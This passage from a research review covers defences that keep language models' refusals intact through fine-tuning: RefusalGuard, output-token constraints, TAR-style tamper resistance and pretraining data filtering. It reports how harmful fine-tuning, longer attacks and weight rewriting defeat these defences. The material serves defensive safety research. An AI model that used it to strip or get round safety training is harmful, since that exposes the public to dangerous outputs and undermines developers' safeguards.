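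Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, take the opposite approach and protect the refusal directions a model already has. Before fine-tuning, they find a cone of refusal directions at several layers and record the subspace it spans. They leave the original weights alone and train small modules that edit the activations while the model runs. The training reduces

task error + λ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

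where h is an activation before the edit, h′ is the activation after it, and P keeps only the part of the change that lies in the refusal subspace. The number λ sets how heavily that part counts. If the refusal subspace is the second of two coordinates, an edit of (3, 1) adds a penalty of λ, while an edit of (3, 0) adds none. The model can therefore learn freely in every other direction.

This resembles the optimal feedback controller in motor control, which does not correct variation that doesn't affect the outcome. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri do not make this comparison.

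The table shows what happened when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on three kinds of harmless data. The ranges cover three safety tests.

| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful requests that succeeded, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 34–39% | 3.5–5.0% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
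| Medical questions | 33–38% | 4.0–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

They also fine-tuned the model on ten harmful examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, 69 to 75 per cent of harmful requests succeeded, compared with at most 2 per cent with RefusalGuard. RefusalGuard reduced performance more in this experiment, with accuracy on mathematics problems at 67 per cent instead of 76.

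The damage from ordinary fine-tuning looks unusually severe. Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and medical questions from the same collections, and the resulting models complied with at most 1.4 per cent of harmful requests. Differences in the training recipes and safety tests may explain the gap, but RefusalGuard may still prevent less damage in developers' own training than it did in testing.

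A comparison that varies only λ is more informative, because it separates the effect of the penalty from that of the editing modules. With λ at zero, 41 per cent of attacks succeeded. The success rate fell to 12 per cent at 0.1 and 7 per cent at 0.5, the same as before fine-tuning. The average task score fell from 0.781 to 0.772 and then 0.749.

This success supports the view that a small subspace strongly influences refusal, and that a model can learn most of a new task without changing that subspace. This is compatible with the failure to find a separate safety subspace in the weights, because the penalty acts on activations. However, the loss of accuracy suggests that refusal and task learning are not fully separate in the activations either. Penalising a random subspace of the same size would show how much of the benefit comes from protecting refusal.

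Qi and colleagues had earlier protected outputs instead of activations. They fine-tuned models under a constraint that kept the probabilities of the first five output tokens close to their original values. After training on harmful examples, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers 4.6 per cent of the time with the constraint and 88.9 per cent without it. When they trained the model to summarise conversations, the constraint reduced the rate from 23.4 to 3.2 per cent, with little loss in summary quality.

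Both methods work only if the person doing the fine-tuning uses them. They suit a company that fine-tunes models for customers, including customers who might slip harmful examples into the training data. Someone with a copy of the weights can train without the penalty, so neither method protects a released model against deliberate removal of its safety training.

### Training against simulated attacks

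Developers who release weights need a defence that keeps working when someone else controls the training. One approach is to rehearse the attack. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, describe the general form as

defence loss = ordinary loss + λR(θ′)

where θ′ is the set of weights that the model would have after a simulated attack, and R is large if those weights have a property the developer wants to avoid. At each stage, the developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful data, measures the result, and adjusts the real model so that the same attack would achieve less. The best-known example is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which simulates attacks of several steps. Other defences use the same form to make an attacked model lose its general abilities, so that the attacker ends up with something useless.

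TAR has done poorly in later tests. Zloczower and colleagues report that a 2025 re-test overturned the original conclusions about TAR and another defence by changing details such as the random seed, the training software or the data. Hossain and colleagues found that the worst harmfulness score of the published TAR version of Llama 3 8B was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. However, even before any attack, the TAR version scored 0.18 on a general-knowledge test, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. When they applied TAR themselves, it lowered average harmfulness under deliberate attack from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model and had no effect in two others.

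Part of the problem is that attackers don't have to use the attack that developers simulated. Hossain and colleagues tuned another defence, Booster, against a deliberately weak attack. This cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3 8B after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But under a full-strength attack, every version of Booster and TAR in this comparison scored at least 0.82.

Zloczower and colleagues tested defences against an attacker who trains for longer. They applied six defences, not including TAR, to four models and fine-tuned each defended model on the same 9,000 harmful examples for three passes. They did this at three training strengths. Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the greatest strength, the defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version ended at 0.528.

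A defence called VAA was a partial exception. It kept the harmfulness of Zephyr 7B below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model scored only 0.43 on capability before the attack, compared with 0.66 for the undefended one. Some other attacks also damaged the model's abilities as they made it more harmful. Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between defences may be noise, but a rise in all 72 runs is hard to attribute to chance.

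These failures are little evidence of how many directions control refusal. The six defences work in different ways, and most do not target a specific refusal direction. We would expect them to fail if training can reach harmful behaviour by many routes, and the failures would look much the same whether one direction or ten controlled refusal. A defence that only makes harmful behaviour harder to learn delays an attacker, who decides how long to train, much as incompatible virtual surgeries delayed people only until they had practised.

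### Filtering out the knowledge

Refusal training affects how a model uses its knowledge, so removing the refusals leaves the knowledge available. Filtering dangerous information out of the training data avoids relying on refusals, because the model can't reveal information it never learned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) justifies filtering on the grounds that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining.

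In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their strongest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, which was about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A less strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which decided whether to keep them. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

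The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the comparison defences, which were all applied after pretraining. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so they still need other safeguards.

The newest re-test raises doubts about the size of this advantage. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, point out that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs but learn at different speeds. They changed the weights of the filtered and unfiltered models in ways that affect learning speed but kept their outputs the same, then fine-tuned both models briefly. The table shows average accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions after this fine-tuning.

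| Model | Questions used in the fine-tuning | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the questions it had trained on and more than half of its disadvantage on new ones. Rosati and colleagues conclude that, given this effect, filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance. This goes further than their results support, because they ran each comparison three times, for 293 training steps instead of 10,000, and the filtered model still scored lower on new questions than the unfiltered model as released. Their mathematical argument is stronger. They construct a simple model that contains no information about the correct answers but learns them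 in one step, which shows that missing information cannot by itself guarantee slow learning.

Researchers have also recently tried to extend or strengthen filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested it in models of protein sequences with 35 million to 3 billion weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at modelling viral proteins without harming their performance on other proteins. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by actively training against unwanted knowledge during pretraining, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. To match an unfiltered model on medical text, their billion-weight model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model trained only with filtering. This result also measures how fast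 a model learns from one particular set of weights, so it needs the same check that Rosati and colleagues applied to the earlier models.

Filtering training data cannot replace every safety disposition. A model needs only ordinary knowledge of language to write an abusive message or flatter a user, and no developer could filter that knowledge out. A few training steps can be enough to switch off refusal in a model that already has the relevant knowledge, while teaching a filtered model the missing subject appears to take far more. This difference fits the earlier distinction between selecting an ability and carrying it out, and it suggests that refusal works as a selector. Filtering's success or failure is not direct evidence of how many directions control refusal, so the selector could involve one direction or many.
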